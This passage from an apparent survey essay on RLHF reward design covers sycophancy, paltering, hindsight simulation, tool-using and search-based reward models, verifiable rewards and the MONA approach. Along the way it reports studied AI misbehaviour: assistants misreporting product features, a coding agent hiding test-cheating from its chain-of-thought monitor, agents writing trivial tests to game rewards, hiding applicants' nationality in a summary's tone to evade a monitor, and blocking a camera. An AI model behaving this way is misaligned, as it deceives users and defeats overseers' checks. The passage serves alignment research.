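People with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, and the human results have not been overturned. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not redo the programming experiment, repeat the study with raters, or retrain with the task-specific reward model. It remains unclear whether a developer who trained a model competently would see the same effect, and whether it would be similar in size.

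### Raters and users

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems, but they attribute it to companies optimising for feedback from users rather than from hired annotators.

A hired rater has instructions, may have time to check sources, and gains nothing from a flattering answer to someone else's question. A user knows the circumstances behind the question and may later find out whether the advice worked, but may also give a thumbs-up just because the answer was pleasant. Users may not see all of the model's work, either. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it consulted. The disputed experiment does not fully separate the two groups, because its general reward model learned from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judged answers to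 their own prompts.

A clear case of user feedback going wrong came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following month, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automatic evaluations and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

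OpenAI's explanation did not come from a controlled test, so it does not establish how much the clicks contributed. If the explanation is right, it counts against the idea that feedback improves whenever it comes from people closer to the consequences. A user who shares a business plan knows far more about the business than a contractor does. But a user who reads "this is a brilliant plan" clicks months before there are any sales figures, and the click may mostly record how the praise felt. Sharma and colleagues had already found that a preference model tended to reward agreement. In this case, the signal from users apparently encouraged flattery that the main reward signal had restrained.

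### What the model knows and what it says

A model may mislead people because it no longer represents the truth accurately, or because it does but its output doesn't reflect it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for whether it is true.

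Liang and colleagues' main test is a simulated shop. The assistant receives a table of a product's features, but the customer sees only the price. The customer wants a particular feature, which the table lists as present, lists as absent or leaves blank. This is close to the situation in the theory of partial observability, because the assistant has information that the person judging it lacks. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The results table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

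| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so without asking, a customer could be 33% confident that the table confirmed a feature. Hearing "yes, it has that" raised this to about 73% before RLHF, but only to 39% afterwards.

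To measure what the model "believed", Liang and colleagues put the same matter to it as a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the answer. They then calculated

bullshit index = 1 − |r(p, c)|

where p is that probability, c is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false, and r is the correlation between them. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and third, the index is about 0.86. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on the truth.

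After RLHF the index rose by about 0.29. The model made far more claims to which it assigned a low probability, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than worse at identifying it. A multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief, but the shop results support the same conclusion, because the assistant misreported product features that were in its input.

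The size of the effect probably depends on the setting. In the shop, the assistant has private information and the customer would like to hear yes. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training increased four forms of misleading language by 8% to 10% each, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. Another language model labeled those forms, and human judges agreed with one another only slightly about what counted.

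One form, paltering, was especially harmful to customers. It means saying things that are literally true to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After RLHF it became more common, and the associated loss in the value of people's purchases rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. A rater who checked every sentence of such a reply would find no errors. To mark it down, she would need to know what the assistant had left out, either by seeing the product table or by finding out what happened to the buyer.

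## Rewards that check the world

In the simulated shop, the rating that trained the assistant came before the customer found out whether her purchase had the feature she wanted. Developers who accept the critics' diagnosis try to add the missing information to the reward. Some methods correct raters' mistaken beliefs about the world, and others give the reward model evidence that the policy already had.

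### Ratings after the outcome

The simplest remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this in a shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. Suppose a user talks to the assistant and then takes some action a, such as buying a television. In simplified form, the paper compares two ways of valuing that action:

foresight = Σ_w b(w | conversation) · u(w, a)

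hindsight = Σ_w m(w) · u(w, a)

b is the rater's belief about the world after the conversation, and m is the estimate of a simulator that does not receive the conversation. An assistant can raise the first score by making the rater more optimistic, but nothing it writes can change m. Silver and Sutton would prefer ratings given after a real purchase. Such ratings are slow to collect, and some raters would suffer the effects of bad advice. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the purchase and its outcome.

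Each case in the simulated shop offered three products, each with a price and eight features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared the service of two assistants. For ordinary RLHF, it did so straight after the conversation, while for the hindsight version it first learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so paying $1,750 when $1,400 would have been enough gave a utility of 0.8.

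A Llama-2-7B assistant trained with ordinary RLHF using PPO had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. Training with simulated hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model ran the simulations, which is encouraging for developers who have no stronger model to use.

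The team then recruited 200 people online to shop with a Llama-3-8B assistant it had trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service twice, and those who bought a product could return it once they knew whether it met their requirement.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
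| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ordinary RLHF could not have caught the problem because, as the first row shows, people liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. However, hindsight is easy to use in the shop setting, because one fact decides whether a purchase succeeds, the raters used in training learned that fact, and the measure of utility depends mainly on it.

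Hindsight simulation stops an assistant from being rewarded for the rater's false hopes, but the assistant can still exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly treats every television of one brand as having an 8K screen, the assistant gets a higher reward by steering customers to that brand. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does little harm, because its errors are independent of what the assistant writes and the assistant has no incentive to distort them. But the assistant can exploit the television error without distorting it.

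The simulation also has to run long enough. If each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and rewards at a single step differ by at most 1, the paper's bound on the error from stopping after N steps is 0.9^(N+1)/0.1. That is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But longer simulations have more chances to go wrong. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that predict the next state of a text environment, and cites accuracy of about 99% per step in well-structured environments. If errors were independent, such a model would get through 50 steps without a mistake only about 61% of the time, and real customers are less predictable than a well-structured text environment.

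### Later turns of the conversation

A simulator can also stand in for the user's next messages. In the example of the town with two museums, asking which museum the visitor meant was better than guessing, but only a rater who looked ahead would reward it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, replace the rater's forecast with sampled conversations. They define the reward for a response m_j as

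MR(m_j) = average of R*(conversation so far, m_j, simulated later turns | g)

where g is the user's goal, which the simulated user has and the assistant does not. R* adds a measure of success at the task, a judge's score for how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for length. To limit the cost, the simulation runs for only a few turns, and two were enough to get most of the benefit.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response gives a function that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the function. A test of immediate success gave both responses zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The reward that took the next two turns into account was much higher for the question.

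Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such rewards and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. After DPO on newly generated conversations, the trained model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and its code passed 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0%. The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements like these, and the absolute gains are small. The results with people are more persuasive. In a study of 201 people who wrote a document with an assistant, those who had the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who had the original model.

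Training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it sought clarification for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. One participant complained that the assistant was not up to date enough to help with a recent sporting event. More simulated turns would not have solved this, because the simulated user was a language model whose knowledge also had a cutoff date.

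### Reward models that look things up

To score answers about the renumbered bus correctly, a reward model has to be able to look up the new timetable. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) built an early version of such a model, called Themis, in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*. Before scoring a response, Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls one if so, and explains what follows from the result. The score becomes r(x, y, c), where c is the record of those steps. With a current timetable as a tool, the same response recommending the number 12 could score well on Monday and badly on Tuesday.

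Li, Chai and colleagues trained Themis and a reward model without tools on the same data and measured how often each preferred the right answer. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Tool | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Translator | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Average over all eight tasks | 75.6 | 93.3 |

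Tools helped most when a single call gave the answer. A calendar gives the day of the week, but the reward model must still interpret the pages a search returns. Search did help when the team trained a separate model for search alone, raising accuracy from 65.1% to 76.1%. The test results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4 wrote many of the wrong answers and the examples of tool use, and the test questions came from the same process as the training data.

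Searching caused trouble again in Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Reward Modeling*. Their system adds the results of separate checks to an ordinary preference score:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y)

One check looks for factual differences between two responses, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. Another writes and runs a small program to test instructions such as a word limit. Averaged over three benchmarks, the ordinary reward model chose correctly 56.5% of the time and the full system 72.5%. That version took its factual evidence from GPT-4o mini's memory. When the system used Google instead, the average fell to 70.3%, and accuracy on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop. Most of the improvement therefore came from making better use of what a language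 model already stored, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models contain more information than their scores reflect. These benchmarks include few questions like the bus example, which a model can't answer from memory.

Judges can also learn when to use a tool. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge trained with reinforcement learning to write code, run it and revise its reasoning before deciding.

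### Rewards for claims that survive a search

Training a policy against a live fact-check is harder than ranking two finished answers, because the policy adapts to the check. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a check that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each and asks a language model whether the pages support it. Rewarding the share of supported claims encouraged short answers, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. Also rewarding the number of facts encouraged correct but irrelevant ones. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model called him an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

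The final reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims and F the number that the search supports. The third part is meant to catch irrelevant answers. With λ = 0.1 and the third part left out, an answer with four claims, all supported, gets 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96, while one with 18 supported claims out of 20 gets 0.86 + 0.29 = 1.15. Across six sets of questions, this reward lowered the proportion of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported ones by 23%. But as the example shows, it can score a detailed answer with two unsupported claims higher than a short one with none.

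*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this trade by using a reward of 1 or 0. An answer gets 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages. The 20-claim answer would now get 0 and the short one 1. But this reward favours short answers, because a model that is right about 98% of its claims would write 10 without an error 82% of the time, but 50 only 36% of the time. In the experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model seems to have limited this effect, since the trained models made nearly as many correct claims as before. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" more often. Its score on a general test of helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a graded reward similar to the first part of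 the formula above. By May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) was using both kinds of reward as baselines for newer methods.

An answer that no page contradicts can still be false. If a model invents a childhood pet for a little-known chemist, the search will probably find nothing about it, and the answer will keep its full reward. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten pages per prompt before training began, so the reward would not reflect later changes. Their evaluation also uses a language model to compare claims with retrieved text, so it may miss some of the same errors.

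### Rewards from running a program

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without interpreting any evidence. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. Tülu 3's checks compared mathematical answers with known ones and tested whether responses followed checkable instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. DeepSeek-R1 made the method widely known two months later. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it had found that policies could exploit them in long training runs, but it used them in R1 itself for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

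R1 used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which turns a pass or a fail into a training signal by comparison. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's signal is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

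Software can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose a shop opens at 9:00 and closes at 17:00, and the prompt asks for a function that returns whether the shop is open at a given time. The tests cover 8:15, 10:00, 12:30 and 20:00. A model writes a function that returns "open" whenever the hour is from 9 through 17. The function passes all four tests and earns the full reward, but it gives the wrong answer from 17:00 to 17:59.

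The error affects one hour in 24. Ten tests at random times would all miss it with probability (23/24)^10, or about 65%, while a hundred would all miss it only about 1.4% of the time. A careful developer would test 17:00 directly. If the model could read the tests, it could write a function that only lists the tested times and their answers. And if the shop is closed on Mondays, but neither the prompt nor the tests mention it, a function can pass any number of tests and still report that the shop is open on a Monday. Running code gives the reward real information about what the program does, but somebody still has to judge what it should do, and the developer wrote that judgement down in advance as tests.

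Current systems try to narrow these gaps. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the model's training on programming problems used hidden tests and took account of whether a program ran out of time or memory. For tasks with tools, the reward depends on whether the state of the environment changed correctly. Such a check would catch the agent that wrote "I have cancelled your booking" without contacting the hotel, provided that the check can read the booking system. As tasks get longer, rewards combine program checks with a language model's judgement. For changes to a whole code repository in Keye-VL-2.0's training, several language models may review the edits and test results before another decides whether to accept them. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents in artificially generated environments, gives −1 for a badly formed tool call but has a language model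 judge the final outcome using the results of code checks.

### Rewards from events

Forecasts have a check that nobody needs to write, because the event itself decides. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions whose answers later became known. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With the score's negative as the reward, and q as the true probability, the average reward is

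−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is largest when p = q. If it rains on 70% of days like this one, a forecast of 70% gets an average reward of −0.21, a forecast of 90% gets −0.25, and a forecast of 100% gets −0.30. A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, since a good forecast of 70% scores badly on a dry day. Over many questions, though, this reward corrects the mistake of the raters who thought the shop was open on 90% of evenings.

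With seven forecasts averaged per question, Turtel and colleagues' model reached a Brier score of 0.193 on new questions, about the same as OpenAI's much larger o1. (Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.) It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The team had to remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, because dividing magnifies trivial differences when all the forecasts in a group are similar. Some of the same researchers applied the idea to a larger model in *Future-as-Label* (2026).

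Rewarding forecasts against real outcomes requires questions that resolve clearly. Because waiting months for each reward is impractical, developers mostly train on past events, and must then ensure that the model cannot find the answer in its pretraining data or in pages it retrieves. The reward also depends only on the probability the model gives, so a model can score well despite poor reasoning. And a forecast may not be enough to answer a user's question. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know more than the company's likely revenue.

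### A reward with a description of the world

Each of these methods adds evidence about one claim or outcome. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have a system maintain a description of the whole situation. They use five text-based simulated worlds: a household, science experiments, an online shop, stacks of blocks and an adventure game. As an agent pursues a goal, the reward must estimate after each step how close the agent is to reaching it. They compare these estimates with reference values, which are t/T for step t of an expert's T steps and 0 for every step of a random, failed attempt.

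Shen and colleagues trained their RLHF-style reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on pairs in which one example was closer to the goal. They call it stateless because it scores each step separately. Their alternative, StateFactory, needs no training on these worlds. After every step, a 20-billion-parameter language model updates a list of objects and their attributes and a similar list for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the two lists. If the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet and the mug is hot but on the table, one of the two attributes matches, so the score would be near one half.

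The paper measures error as √(1 − ρ)/√2, where ρ is the correlation between estimated and true progress. The error is 0 when the correlation is perfect and about 0.71 when there is none.

| | Household | Science | Online shop | Blocks | Adventure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless, trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Stateless, trained on the household only | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
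| Language model as judge, no training | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory, no training | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

The stateless model was the most accurate on average when it was trained on all five worlds. When it was trained on only one, its error rose by an average of 138% in the others. StateFactory was nearly as accurate as the fully trained model without any of that training, but a simple judge was more accurate than StateFactory on blocks and the adventure game.

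This result is weaker evidence about the input claim than the word "stateless" suggests. The stateless model received the goal and the record of actions and observations, so it had the same information about the world as StateFactory. The two systems also differ in size and training. A cleaner comparison keeps StateFactory's method and changes only the description of the world. The error was 0.57 with raw observations, 0.43 with a plain summary, 0.35 with a list of objects, and 0.30 with separate attributes for each object. How a system organises information can therefore matter as much as whether it has the information.

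StateFactory's scores also helped an agent choose actions. When the agent used them to rank its options, its success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks and from 23% to 35% on science experiments. However, the descriptions depend on accurate observations, so a false line in a log would become a false attribute in the list.

### What graders should not receive

Giving a reward more information does not always improve it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, during reinforcement learning. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason for this. When training penalised a coding agent for reasoning openly about cheating its tests, the agent kept cheating but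 learned not to mention it. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning can therefore make it unreliable as evidence for anyone who reads it later.

This is compatible with the example of the shop's status page, where the reward model needed the page that the policy had read but could not alter. The chain of thought, like the final answer, is written by the policy and will change to suit whatever scores it. Liang and colleagues keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt for the same reason. However, a grader that doesn't see the reasoning gives full marks to a correct answer that the model reached by luck or a bad argument.

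### Tasks without a usable check

Much of what people ask a chatbot to do still has no reward of these kinds. A joke, a eulogy or a summary has no answer key. The consequences of advice about a career or a marriage take years to appear, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. No search would reveal the kidney disease that the headache sufferer did not mention. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say that no reliable method exists to verify even long factual answers precisely, and they offer their own reward as an approximation.

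Agents that produce reports, spreadsheets or other finished work are an intermediate case. *Reward Engine* (October 2026) notes that such tasks come with no reward because many solutions are acceptable. Its system writes checks for each task and recomputes the relevant facts from the files, the agent's record and the environment. When a check fails, the system gives a receipt showing the mismatch, for example that it expected 78% and found 92%. A new check may itself be wrong, perhaps by reading the wrong column, so the system first tries it on examples with known labels. The paper did not test reinforcement learning with these rewards, so it is not yet known whether they would remain reliable when a policy trains on them.

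| Method | Extra input to the reward | Who supplies it | What the experiments found | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Simulated result of the user's decision | A language model | Regret fell from 64% to 23% | The simulator's own false beliefs |
| Simulated conversation | Likely later turns and the user's goal | A language model playing the user | Satisfaction rose by 17.6% | Real users' unusual needs, recent events |
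| Tools for the reward model | Results from calendars, search or code | Outside services | Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.3%; search gave mixed results | Questions that one lookup cannot settle |
| Retrieved pages | Web pages about the answer's claims | Search engine and a language model | False claims fell by 39.3% | Claims that no page mentions |
| Program checks | Test results or the environment's state | Developers who write the checks | Large gains in mathematics | Whatever the tests leave out |
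| Resolved events | Whether the event happened | The world, through a record of the outcome | A 14-billion-parameter model matched o1 | Advice and questions that never resolve |
| World description | List of objects and attributes | A language model reading observations | Error of 0.297, against 0.282 for a trained stateless model | False or missing observations |

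## The case for judging responses rather than outcomes

A reward that depends on events gives a policy an incentive to cause those events by any means it can find. The sleep assistant's reward, for example, came from a watch that a housemate could wear. Some researchers therefore see leaving the state of the world out of the reward as a safeguard. If someone scores a suggestion before anyone acts on it, an unforeseen result cannot raise the score.

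Suppose the assistant can make one of three suggestions. The figures are minutes of sleep gained.

| Suggestion | Gain according to the watch | Gain the evaluator expects | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar evening routine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar evening routine | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Lend the watch to a housemate who sleeps longer | 90 | 0 | 0 |

A policy trained on the watch's readings suggests lending the watch, which does nothing for the user. A policy trained on the evaluator's forecasts suggests the familiar routine. Neither suggests the unfamiliar routine, which is the best of the three. If nobody could lend the watch, training on its readings would work better, because the policy would find the unfamiliar routine and the extra 10 minutes that the evaluator did not expect. Judging responses avoids bad surprises but also misses good ones, so its value depends on which kind the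 policy can find.

### Approval as the objective

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from people's choices, had proposed a design of this kind in a 2014 essay. The AI system estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such a system approval-directed, in contrast to a goal-directed system, which chooses actions for their results. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, he defined the quantity to maximise as V(a), which is how good the operator would judge action a to be after reflection.

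V(a) has no term for what happens after the action. Consequences affect it only through Hugh, who should give a higher rating to the action he expects to turn out better. The misinformed raters in the shop example scored answers the same way, by averaging over their own beliefs. Christiano sees this dependence on the overseer's beliefs as mostly a strength, though he accepts that it limits what the system can do. If Arthur plays chess, he makes only moves that look good to both him and Hugh, so he plays no better than the weaker judge of the two.

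In return, Christiano expects design mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the error, because correcting it would interfere with that goal. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits the claim that people will notice problems, since they soon noticed the flattery. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, fits it less well because the rater has no false statement to catch.

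Hugh also has to rate actions on the right scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so he crosses. If Hugh instead rates crossing +1 when the bridge holds and −1,000 when it collapses, and rates the detour 0.9 either way, Arthur expects about −9 for crossing and takes the detour. The same distortion affected the choices of the well-informed raters in the shop.

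Readers of the essay disagreed about how capable the overseer must be. One suggested that an approval-directed system needs an overseer only slightly more intelligent than itself, who can correct it as it goes, whereas a goal-directed system needs someone who can specify the right goal in advance. The same reader added that the system must have no information hidden from the overseer. The policy that could read the shop's status page violated that condition, and so does any agent whose rater sees only its final message.

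Another reader imagined Arthur testing every possible action on a simulated copy of Hugh, and eventually finding one whose description manipulates Hugh into approving it. A respondent conceded that a long enough search finds actions that Hugh misjudges, and proposed making Hugh more capable than whatever process generates the options. How to do that is still a research question, and it gets harder as the policy improves.

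Christiano defended RLHF on similar grounds in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay about his work on the method from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that the simplest plausible approaches to alignment have people, perhaps with AI help, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to produce actions that score well. This contradicts the feedback claim, because raters in Christiano's account are supposed to predict what a response will do.

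He conceded that evaluating consequences is hard, and that a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He also acknowledged that evaluators would struggle to estimate this risk during training. He thought it unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, and noted that many proposed remedies still involve learning from expensive evaluations of actions. In an interview, he described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The evaluator can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could do.

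### One step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that does not judge responses by their outcomes. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In the multi-step kind, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would earn the reward without the other.

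In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s_i learns to choose the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + the expected rewards of all later steps

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In training, the agent takes a step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website, and the overseer scores it without seeing what it leads to. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's choice of that step using that score alone, so rewards from later steps never count towards it. The agent then takes its next step from wherever the first one led, and the process repeats. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

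In one example, an agent writes tests for a function that returns whether a shop is open, then writes the function. The first reward is for valid and correct tests, and the second is for the share of those tests that the function passes. Thorough tests earn 1.0, and the agent's function passes 80% of them, for a total of 1.8. If every test uses a time when the shop is open, the tests are still correct and earn 1.0, but a function that always returns "open" passes them all, for a total of 2.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the useless tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 1.0 for both sets of tests, so training does not push the agent towards the useless ones, even though the overseer never noticed the trick.

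Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on simple Python problems. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on better, held-back tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the held-back tests. Both received the same scores for each step, so the difference came only from whether the reward for the second step could influence the first.

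In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality (Welsh applicants were to be accepted) but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described one Welsh woman's finances favourably, although her income exceeded her expenses by only $355. When the team changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary called the same margin extremely low. The agent trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

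The monitor seems to have had little effect. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by accident, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and so rarely tried it.

The third test used a grid containing two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent gained 1 point for each block it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one, as intended. The grid was simple enough for the team to vary how many steps ahead the agent planned, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the team added errors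 to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizon let it do so without cheating.

These experiments isolate the effect of short-sighted training well, but they are far from realistic agent settings. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, the team told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have solved the problems too well for further training to make much difference.

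### What the method gives up

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method will almost always earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. They think it could still exceed human ability, since judging a plan is often easier than devising one, but only with plans whose value the overseer can recognise.

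Judging responses rather than outcomes is easiest to justify when the reward is unreliable. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is a good one even if nobody understands it. But if an agent earns money with a strategy that nobody understands, the strategy may be brilliant, or it may exploit something the reward left out. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was still limited. But they also compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, since each selects for whatever it fails to catch.

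MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work in one step, such as looking up the answers to known tests or flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot fix sycophancy. Ordinary single-turn RLHF already optimizes one step at a time, as MONA does, so adopting MONA there would change nothing, and raters would be as easy to mislead as before.

The evidence favours judging by outcome when someone can check whether a single answer is correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers in their control experiment, the question-answering model misled people less, partly because its arguments were poor. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not reward persuasive explanations, and raters often marked themselves unsure. A reward for approval would have favoured explanations that removed those doubts.

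The two approaches conflict more directly over hindsight. Liang and colleagues improved their shopping assistant by showing the rater how a simulated purchase turned out. Farquhar and colleagues think that foresight, combined with better ways of catching single-step tricks, will be safer for systems far more capable than people. To show the danger of hindsight, they passed the summary from the first step of the loan task to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded it according to the resulting decision, rather than an evaluator's view of whether it looked good. They still trained the agent one step at a time, but it again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone.

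The results are compatible. In the shop, the simulated outcome depended on whether a product had a feature, which the assistant's reply could not change. In the loan task, the outcome depended on a decision-maker whom the summary could influence in unwanted ways. Evidence about outcomes helps when the policy can affect that evidence only by doing the job better. As agents gain more ways to act, fewer measurements will meet that condition.

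Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of giving approval by how far they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to predict how she would finish the task herself and approve a step only if it would help. This restricts the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. The team usually prefers a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier. Letting the agent finish the task in the real world and then scoring the first step by the result would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice that a summary secretly encodes nationality, expect it to do well, and raise its price without telling anyone why.

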